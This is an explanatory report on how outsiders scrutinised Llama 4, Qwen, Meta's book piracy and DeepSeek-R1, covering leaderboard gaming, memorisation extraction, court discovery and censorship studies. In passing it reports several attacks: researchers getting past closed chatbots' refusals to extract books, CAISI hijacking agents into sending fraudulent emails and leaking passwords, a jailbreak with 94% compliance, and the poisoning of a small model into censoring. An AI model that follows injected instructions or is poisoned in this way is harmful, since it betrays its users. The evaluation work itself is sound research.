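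LMArena could have run a similar check on a closed model through its developer's service. However, a company can change the model behind a service without telling anyone, but it cannot change copies that people have downloaded. Singh and colleagues also warn that nothing guaranteed that a listed model matched the one sold to customers.

Releasing the weights also made Meta's alternative explanation easier to test. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that had not yet set up the new models properly. Faulty setups may well have caused some of the complaints, but anyone with enough computing power could run the released model and look for the fault.

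Singh and colleagues learned the number of private variants from their survey; studying the released file could not have revealed it. They had no access to the private scores, so it is still unclear how much the 27 variants differed or whether the version that scored 1417 was among them.

The best evidence about who was responsible came from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who told the *Financial Times* in an interview reported in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was a senior insider, but he had said that he'd had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after open disagreements with its management. His account fits the leaderboard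 evidence, but it leaves out who chose the experimental version and how that person made the decision.

Meta disclosed little about what went into training. Its announcement says only that the data totaled more than 30 trillion tokens from "diverse text, image, and video datasets". Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test questions, saying "we would never do that". Meta could also have trained on questions from LMArena itself, because developers who test models there collect what users ask. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Cohere model with and without such data, then compared it with a Llama model on 500 questions drawn from the site. The Cohere model won 23.5% of comparisons when none of its training examples came from the site, and 49.9% when 70% did. LMArena notes that an AI judge, not human voters, decided those comparisons. The experiment shows that training on this data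 could help a developer, but it doesn't show that Meta trained on it.

### Testing a score with half a question

With the weights, outsiders have one way to investigate a denial like Al-Dahle's, even though developers don't disclose their train-test overlap. An outsider can show the model part of a test question and see whether it produces the rest, which is the same completion test a novelist could try on a book.

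Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). One question in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 mathematics problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, which asks when 2 to the power of 24 is a perfect nth power, then answered it correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B invented a different question.

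They repeated this for the whole set and for newer problems, showing each model the first 60% of every question.

| Model and test | Completed the question exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B on LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

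Qwen completed none of the newer LiveMathBench questions, though it should have completed some if it were just good at guessing how mathematicians finish their sentences. Results on AIME, a school competition, were similar: Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 questions and none from 2025. This gap is strong evidence that many of the older questions were in its training data.

Wu and colleagues think the test questions entered Qwen's training data through huge collections of web pages, including code repositories that store test problems next to their solutions, and they note that such material is very hard to remove. Their result isn't evidence that Alibaba included the questions on purpose. Nor does it show that Qwen lacks real ability, since Qwen still did better than Llama on new arithmetic problems. But the old test scores don't show how much of its performance came from memory.

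The leaked questions had already misled other researchers. Several teams had reported that Qwen2.5 improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. The same training did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was helping Qwen retrieve memorised answers, so they randomly generated new arithmetic problems after the models' release and trained on those. This produced steady gains with correct rewards but no reliable improvement with random ones.

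This method works best with weights, because the tester can enter part of a sentence without the formatting and hidden instructions that a chat service usually adds. Anyone could try it on the released Llama 4 models. If the models completed many test questions, Al-Dahle's denial would be hard to maintain. As with books, a failure to complete them would prove little, and it would not be evidence about the unreleased experimental version.

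### What happened to Meta and to the leaderboard

Meta answered its critics, although it had no evident duty to. According to Heise, it said it had been experimenting. LMArena blamed Meta's interpretation of its policy and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. But LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had limited the public ranking to models that outsiders could download or use elsewhere. LMArena listed the experimental version anyway, so it shared responsibility for the misleading rank.

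LMArena then changed its rules. By mid-2025, its *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed LMArena to publishing a list of retired models and releasing all votes behind the leaderboard. The version of April 30, 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses what Meta did more directly. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Scores from anonymous testing stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

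These rules make it riskier to repeat the switch, particularly for open-weight developers, whose released models anyone can check. They do much less about selection. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to about three variants at a time, but it still allows many variants and reports their results privately. It also promises less data than before, since the 2026 rules offer only "portions" of the data, while the 2025 rules offered every vote.

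Meta's reputation suffered among the developers who had been its strongest supporters. Interconnects called the advertised results "fake" and saw Meta's decision not to release the winning model as a major slight to its community. LMArena announced no suspension or other penalty for Meta, and The Decoder's reports mention no action by a court or regulator.

The most serious consequence on record was inside Meta. LeCun said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and that many people left. LeCun is the only source for this. Llama 4 had also disappointed in other ways, so Zuckerberg may have been as angry about the model as about how his staff had advertised it. In a test of understanding long stories, for example, Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly at a length where Gemini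 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%.

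## Llama and pirated books: evidence from weights and evidence from court

Meta trained several Llama models on pirated books. Outsiders learned this in three ways. Meta named one pirated collection in its report on the first Llama, a lawsuit forced it to hand over internal documents, and researchers recovered long passages of books from the weights.

### What Meta's own reports named

When Meta released Llama 1 in February 2023, it named Books3 as one of its data sources. Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 books, many still in copyright, that had circulated online since 2020. Anyone with a copy could check whether Meta had used a particular book.

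Later reports were vaguer. Llama 1 met two of the seven items on data acquisition that Islam and Zaman scored, Llama 2 met one and Llama 3.1 met none. Court papers later showed that the "publicly available sources" behind Llama 2 also included Books3, which was publicly available in the sense that anyone could download it.

Legal risk may explain the change, though this is a guess about Meta's motive. By naming Books3, Meta had given copyright owners evidence they could use in court, and a vaguer report gave them much less. Other developers could also conclude that disclosing less about their training data is legally safer.

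### What came out in court

In 2023, a group of authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman sued Meta in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American lawsuits include a stage called discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. A judge can enforce these demands. Much of what the authors obtained appears in Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). The two sides agreed on most of the facts in the ruling.

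Meta's staff wanted books because long, well-written text helps a model keep track of long passages. One employee said it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP". Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally did not own the rights to license their authors' books for AI training. Some publishers never replied, and only one proposed a price.

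In October 2022, Meta had downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers books and articles free whether or not they are in copyright. At first it wanted only to find out whether such books improved training, and planned to license them if they did. In spring 2023, after licensing talks had failed and staff had taken the question to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen contained most of the books that certain publishers could have licensed to it. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries. The downloads included at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors in the case.

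Even a complete list of training data would have left most of this out. Meta already had LibGen when it published the Llama 1 report, but it was still only testing the books, so it could omit them from the list without saying anything false. Such a list also wouldn't show that the company had considered paying and then changed its mind. The evidence for that was in internal messages and employees' memories.

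### Measuring memorisation with the weights

Testing the weights requires no court order. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much of a given book a model has memorised. Their method has four steps.

1. Take a stretch of 100 tokens from the book and split it in half.
2. Run the whole stretch through the model. For each of the last 50 tokens, record the probability that the model assigned to the token that really comes next in the book.
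3. Multiply those 50 probabilities together. The result is the chance that the model, given the first half, would write the second half exactly.
4. Move ten characters forward and repeat until the end of the book.

*The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping stretches in this way.

Multiplying the probabilities in the third step makes the test demanding. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the chance of producing all 50 is about one in a quadrillion. At 0.9 per token, it is about 0.5%. For a chance of about one half, the probabilities must average about 0.986. Ordinary prose can continue in many ways, so a model is rarely that certain of every token unless it has memorised the passage. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its chance was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 0.871 per token.

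People with the weights can calculate this chance exactly in a single run, without waiting for the model to produce the passage. An outsider who sees only a closed model's answers would have to estimate it by prompting the model repeatedly. If a passage has a 0.1% chance of appearing, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it. Repeating that for every stretch of *The Great Gatsby* would take about 80 million prompts. With weights, Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments in 394 days of graphics processor time, or about three hours each.

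They also checked the method for false alarms. When they ran it on Llama models with novels published after training had ended, almost nothing passed the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. In one novel, no other passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being reproduced. They then used a book of essays to test Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data had not included whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only famous passages that appear all over the internet, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

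### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

The table shows what share of each of two books lies within at least one extractable passage, at three levels of difficulty. All three models had Books3 in their training data. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the lawsuit.

| Model and book | Chance of at least 50% | At least 10% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
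| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |

These figures are for short passages, and the tester prompts the model with the real text before each one, so a person would need half the book to get the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to recover *Harry Potter* in one continuous run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it repeatedly choose the most probable continuation, with a little help at the start of each chapter. It produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

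Few books are this extractable. The researchers tested 200 from Books3, half chosen at random and half picked to include books by the authors who were suing and both popular and obscure titles. For most, less than 2% was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, even at the lowest threshold. Results also varied between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had memorised about 4% and 6%. The published percentages are closer to minimums than to estimates, because the results also depend on how much text the tester supplies. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and almost 80% with 800 tokens.

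Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size, so outsiders could recover more of Meta's training data from the weights even as Meta published less about where that data came from. Outsiders could also investigate developers that had disclosed nothing about books. Cooper and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had very likely trained their models on at least parts of some books in Books3, though not necessarily on the Books3 copies.

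Meta trained Llama on Books3, which included Kadrey's novel, but almost none of the novel can be recovered from the weights. If Meta had never named Books3 and no court had ordered it to produce documents, an extraction test would have given Kadrey no basis for a lawsuit.

J. K. Rowling would have had much stronger evidence that Meta trained on her work, but none that Meta pirated it. The model could have memorised the same words if Meta had bought the e-book and trained on that. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether the people behind the data consented to its use.

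### Extracting books from closed models

Developers of closed models can face this kind of test too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered large parts of books from commercial services by giving each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Two models complied directly, and the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two. Until then, it was reasonable to think that only open-weight developers faced such tests, because closed chatbots don't usually continue a user's text, are trained to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and don't normally show users the probabilities.

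| Closed model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The share counts only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, a much stricter requirement than 50 tokens, so it isn't comparable with the Llama percentages. The four results can't be ranked against each other either, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the best run they found. Across all the copyrighted books they tried, most runs recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score doesn't show how much of the rest it had memorised.

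This result considerably narrows the advantage of having the weights. For a few dollars, an outsider can sometimes show that a closed model has memorised a famous book, and a judge can easily understand such evidence. The weights are still better for measuring how likely a model is to produce a passage, and for finding memorised passages that a chatbot would refuse to recite. They also helped the closed-model study, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that earlier tests had shown Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. The Llama result is also easier to repeat, since Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service by late November 2025.

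### Why Meta won and Anthropic paid

On June 25, 2025, Chhabria ruled that Meta's copying of the thirteen authors' books to train Llama was fair use, a defence in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Chhabria thought Meta's purpose highly "transformative", because people read a novel for pleasure but use Llama to edit emails or write code. To overcome that, the authors had to show serious harm to their sales.

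Judge Chhabria called the plaintiffs' two main arguments "clear losers". The first was that Llama could reproduce their books. Neither side's expert had got a Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from any of them, even with prompts designed for the purpose. The second was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for AI training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since every defendant who relies on fair use has by definition not paid for that use.

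The judge thought the plaintiffs could have won by arguing, as a third point, that AI models will flood the market with competing books and reduce human authors' sales. But they had barely mentioned this and offered no evidence about their own sales. He wrote that they had "made the wrong arguments", that companies in Meta's position would often lose, and that his ruling bound only these thirteen people. Two days later he also dismissed a claim that Meta had unlawfully removed copyright information from the books. Barry Sookman (2025) reports that this claim failed because the copying itself was fair use.

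It is unclear whether better evidence from the weights would have changed the result. Cooper and colleagues published their first findings a month before the ruling, after the parties had finished gathering evidence on the thirteen authors' claims. Mark Lemley, one of the paper's authors, had represented Meta in the case. The findings support Chhabria in one respect, because Llama had memorised little of most of the authors' books. The exception was *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the thirteen. Llama 3.1 70B could supply most of that book in 50-token pieces when given enough of the preceding text. Fifty tokens is the standard length for such tests, so the experts' ceiling may partly reflect how they tested.

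Even so, Coates would probably have lost on this point. Chhabria asked whether people would use Llama instead of buying the book, and Llama does not give a free copy to someone who has to type in one page to get the next. Memorisation of the kind found for *Harry Potter* would have been far more damaging to Meta, but Rowling was not a plaintiff.

Anthropic fared worse in court than Meta, though it had released no weights for Claude. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided two days before *Kadrey*, Judge William Alsup also held that training was fair use. But he ruled separately that fair use did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a permanent library. *Copywrong* (2025), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm MBHB, describes Anthropic's victory as partial and Meta's as complete. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action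 over the pirated library.

Chhabria rejected Alsup's approach. In his view, a court must judge the download by what the company meant to do with the books, so if training is fair use, downloading for training is too. The two companies had done broadly similar things, and the difference in outcome depended heavily on how each judge treated the download and little on memorisation. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors brought no compelling evidence in either case that a model could reproduce their books.

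Evidence about acquisition also suits a class action better than evidence from the weights. The lead plaintiffs in a class action have to show that the group's members share the same basic complaint. Downloading a shadow library affects every author in it in much the same way, and a list of files is enough to identify them. Memorisation varies by book and by model, and Cooper and colleagues argue that this makes class actions a poor way to bring claims about it. Evidence from the weights would mostly help writers whose books are very popular, who could afford to sue alone.

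Memorisation may matter more in other courts. When the music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, a German court found that a model that has memorised a work can itself contain an infringing copy. OpenAI's model was closed, and the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

If American judges adopted that view, releasing weights would be riskier than keeping them private, because each download could count as distributing a copy. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded one million times, and damages in the United States can reach $150,000 per work. They see no good reason for the law to treat open models more harshly than closed ones. They also doubt that open models deserve blanket protection, since developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate text before training.

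### The claim that is still open

Chhabria's ruling did not decide the claim that Meta had unlawfully distributed the books. Meta had downloaded the shadow libraries with BitTorrent, whose users download pieces of a file from many others and, by default, upload pieces too. Copying a book and distributing it are separate acts under copyright law, so a finding that Meta could copy the books for training doesn't settle whether it could distribute them. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads after a download finished, but it apparently didn't stop them during the download.

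Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta now argues any uploading was an "inherent characteristic" of BitTorrent and therefore part of the same fair use. Publishers in three related cases tried to disprove this by demanding records of how OpenAI and Anthropic had used such software. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused because an expert could test the software instead.

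The weights can't show what Meta's computers uploaded, so the authors have to rely on discovery, which has been slow and incomplete. In early 2025, Meta admitted withholding relevant documents until after the deadline, and Chhabria let the authors gather more evidence. In September 2026, Hixson ordered the company to produce the logs of commands typed on every server it had used for torrenting. A month later, the authors complained that they had received none, while Meta said it was still searching, according to PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks such cases.

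Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that when Meta listed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data, a judge called that "rather fanciful". A judge who doubts an answer can order a better one, which a reader of a technical report can't do.

Discovery can also reveal that a company kept poor records. An employee who testified on Meta's behalf in August 2026 said that Meta had no policy on BitTorrent until 2025 and no record of who had approved the use of LibGen, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026). On October 19, Hixson ordered Meta to identify everyone who made or approved decisions to download shadow libraries containing the plaintiff's works, including group decisions, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Meta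 must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted in July 2023. The public may not see all the answers. Hixson chose to examine some internal data records privately, and he told the plaintiffs to destroy unredacted copies of a licence between Meta and Fox that they had received by mistake.

The thirteen authors have asked for permission to appeal the fair-use ruling, as Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports. Another 231 authors sued Meta in October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026). They allege that Meta has since bought and scanned printed books to train a newer model, Muse Spark, in an effort called Project Vellum.

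Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026) describes an internal slide deck that, according to the authors' filings, labelled pirated datasets "Unsafe" and cited the *Bartz* decision against Anthropic as the reason for Project Vellum. If the filings are accurate, that decision may have changed what Meta does. Meta is fighting to keep its lawyers' reasoning sealed.

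## DeepSeek-R1: outside testing of a developer that discloses little

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anyone could download the weights, and DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained the model. It kept the training data private and wrote little about testing for risks. The company later scored 32 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Outsiders have still learned a great deal about R1 because they could run it themselves, but hardly any had the authority to make DeepSeek explain their findings.

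### The recipe that DeepSeek published

DeepSeek was most open about its method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper that *Nature* later published, describe several stages. They began with a general model called DeepSeek-V3 Base and gave it problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt earned a reward that depended mainly on whether its answer was right. Training then made each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its "advantage":

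advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose four attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over thousands of steps, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever the right attempts have in common.

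Reinforcement learning produced R1-Zero, which solved hard problems but sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained on about 800,000 further examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. This account is detailed enough for other laboratories to test by trying the method, unlike a bare statement that a company trained on "diverse" data.

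### Censorship in the weights and in the app

R1 often avoids subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek could have caused this by training the model to avoid them, which changes the weights, or by putting a filter on its own servers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that monitor questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply. The download doesn't include those filters, so people who run R1 on their own machines can see how it behaves without them. With a closed model, outsiders can't easily tell whether training or a filter is responsible.

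Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that much of R1's censorship is in the weights and persists when people run the model privately. They took subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions about those subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They dropped any question that at least one of three other models flagged as harmful, so that ordinary safety refusals would not count as censorship. Such refusals were common in an older set of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of those questions, because many were dangerous in their own right.

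From the remainder, they kept about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. Because that collection contains only censored questions, it can't be used to measure how often R1 censors, so they had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% on another 20. It censored two thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, the least censored subject.

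Outright refusals were rare. In the larger collection, 97.3% of the censored replies were stock answers that praised China or repeated its government's position. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. It also skipped its usual written reasoning, which gave the researchers a simple sign of censorship to look for.

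Two other teams reported much lower rates. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while the GPT and Llama models refused at most 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and foreign models narrowed on 30 less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology doesn't explain the difference.

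Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent 646 topics in Mandarin to R1 through DeepSeek's own API. Four requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned an empty reply. In another 72 cases, the answer contained none of the topic's key words, although key words did appear in the model's written reasoning. None of these results occurred with 20 neutral topics. The error messages clearly came from DeepSeek's servers, not the model. Either could have caused the 72 evasive answers, and which one did can't be determined through the API.

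| Study | Questions | What counted as censorship | DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | 2,880 in English | A stock answer or refusal without reasoning | Over 90% on 86 of 96 subjects |
| Pan and Xu | 145 in Chinese | A refusal | About 36% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 646, nearly all in Chinese | An error, an empty reply or an answer without the topic's key words | 13% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define censorship. Naseh and colleagues count R1's answer about Taiwan as censorship. It would not count towards Pan and Xu's 36%, because it isn't a refusal, and it would pass Qiu and colleagues' test because it mentions Taiwan. The studies also asked different questions, and Qiu and colleagues included topics in technology and rural affairs that R1 discussed freely. Because the weights are public, a reader who dislikes one definition can test the same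 model using another.

Naseh and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the 800,000 examples censored 0.3% or less. But small models can easily learn to censor. When the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 other training examples, the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores barely changed.

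These results suggest that the most likely source of R1's censorship is the last round of reinforcement learning, in which DeepSeek rewarded harmless replies. The base model's web text probably wasn't the main source, because V3 learned from the same text. If the 800,000 examples had contained much of the censorship, the smaller models should have picked it up. The argument is indirect, and the V3 test ran through a Microsoft service that may have affected the replies. Outsiders could get this far only because DeepSeek had published the weights of several related models and the order in which it trained them, and they still can't tell who chose the forbidden subjects.

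American models also have political blind spots. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, tested ten commercial models from DeepSeek and five American companies. Testers in Australia made identical political requests about ten countries. The American models sometimes behaved as if the speech restrictions of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere.

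### Tests by a rival government

The US government tests DeepSeek's models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first evaluation, published in September 2025. CAISI compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

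The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI built agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

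Some of that difference may come from the extra filters that companies often add to closed models. DeepSeek's own researchers concede that R1 is safer with a filter. A business that downloads only the weights should therefore take the 94% seriously, but that figure may not apply to DeepSeek's app.

NIST reports that in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. That ratio sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

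CAISI has an interest in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and declared that "American AI dominates". A reader might reasonably suspect that the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, would choose tests that American models pass.

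NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) partly answers that suspicion. It covers a later model's capability and cost, but not its security or censorship. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance. It ran V4 on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test to check that it had set the model up properly.

CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one rating using a method from educational testing. The method resembles LMArena's, but it rates models by their answers to questions instead of by comparison with other models. If a model has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *δ*, the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)). On the resulting scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds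 of solving a typical task were about 12 times V4's.

V4 was level with American models released about two months earlier according to DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. Both evaluated the same weights but chose different tests. V4 did very well on mathematics, scoring 97% on one competition set compared with 92% for Opus 4.6. It did badly on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, such as PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language. V4 scored 44% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

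Anyone with enough hardware can download V4 and repeat the public tests. PortBench is harder to check because CAISI keeps the questions private. This prevents developers from training on them, but readers have to trust CAISI on one of the results most damaging to DeepSeek. Some of CAISI's other findings are less favorable to American companies. In 2025 it reported that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. University researchers who used different questions also found support for the censorship finding, which suited Washington best.

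### What peer review added

*Nature* published the R1 paper on September 17, 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. During the review, DeepSeek faced something close to a forum in Bovens's sense. The referees could demand explanations, the editors could reject the paper, and *Nature* published a file of the exchange. But DeepSeek had volunteered for the review, and it had released the model eight months before the paper came out. If the paper had been rejected, DeepSeek would have lost prestige, but people would still have had R1.

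In response to the referees, the DeepSeek team toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it used and the model's safety. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the team trained R1 to reason in the first person because users find this engaging, and acknowledges that this style may lead people to trust the model too much.

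The supplementary material also included the cost of training R1 for the first time. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare examples. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. This leaves out about $6 million for the base model and the earlier experiments on a smaller one, so the popular claim that DeepSeek built R1 for $300,000 is misleading. Outsiders cannot verify the reported hours, because the weights do not show how long training took.

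The team reported that the main fine-tuning set had 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics, and published samples. For the base model's training data, it still named only web pages and e-books, without listing the books or explaining how it got them. Cooper and colleagues' extraction tests had already suggested that DeepSeek trained on parts of some copyrighted books, but it is impossible to tell from the team's description whether any came from a pirated source.

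DeepSeek disclosed more about test questions in its training data. It removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this filter would miss reworded questions, and that scores on tests published before 2024 might therefore be inflated. Readers can tell from this which scores to distrust, but DeepSeek did not estimate how much overlap remained.

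Guo and colleagues rated R1's safety as "moderate", comparable with that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as better with a separate "risk control system", which people who download only the weights don't get. They also warned that users could remove the model's protections by fine-tuning it. They described a safety reward based on 106,000 prompts with replies marked safe or unsafe under "predefined safety guidelines", but they didn't say in the article itself whether those guidelines covered politics. That detail would help to test the suspicion that the last round of training introduced the censorship.

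The referees also asked whether DeepSeek had copied its rivals. In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which would have saved time and money. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) later concluded that the model appeared to be built on stolen American technology. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by those models, so R1 may have learned from them indirectly.

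Two specialists found DeepSeek's rebuttal fairly persuasive. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that the training method works without OpenAI's output. Replication can show that DeepSeek didn't need that output, but not whether it used any. DeepSeek's training records might settle the question, but the referees had to rely on the company's word.

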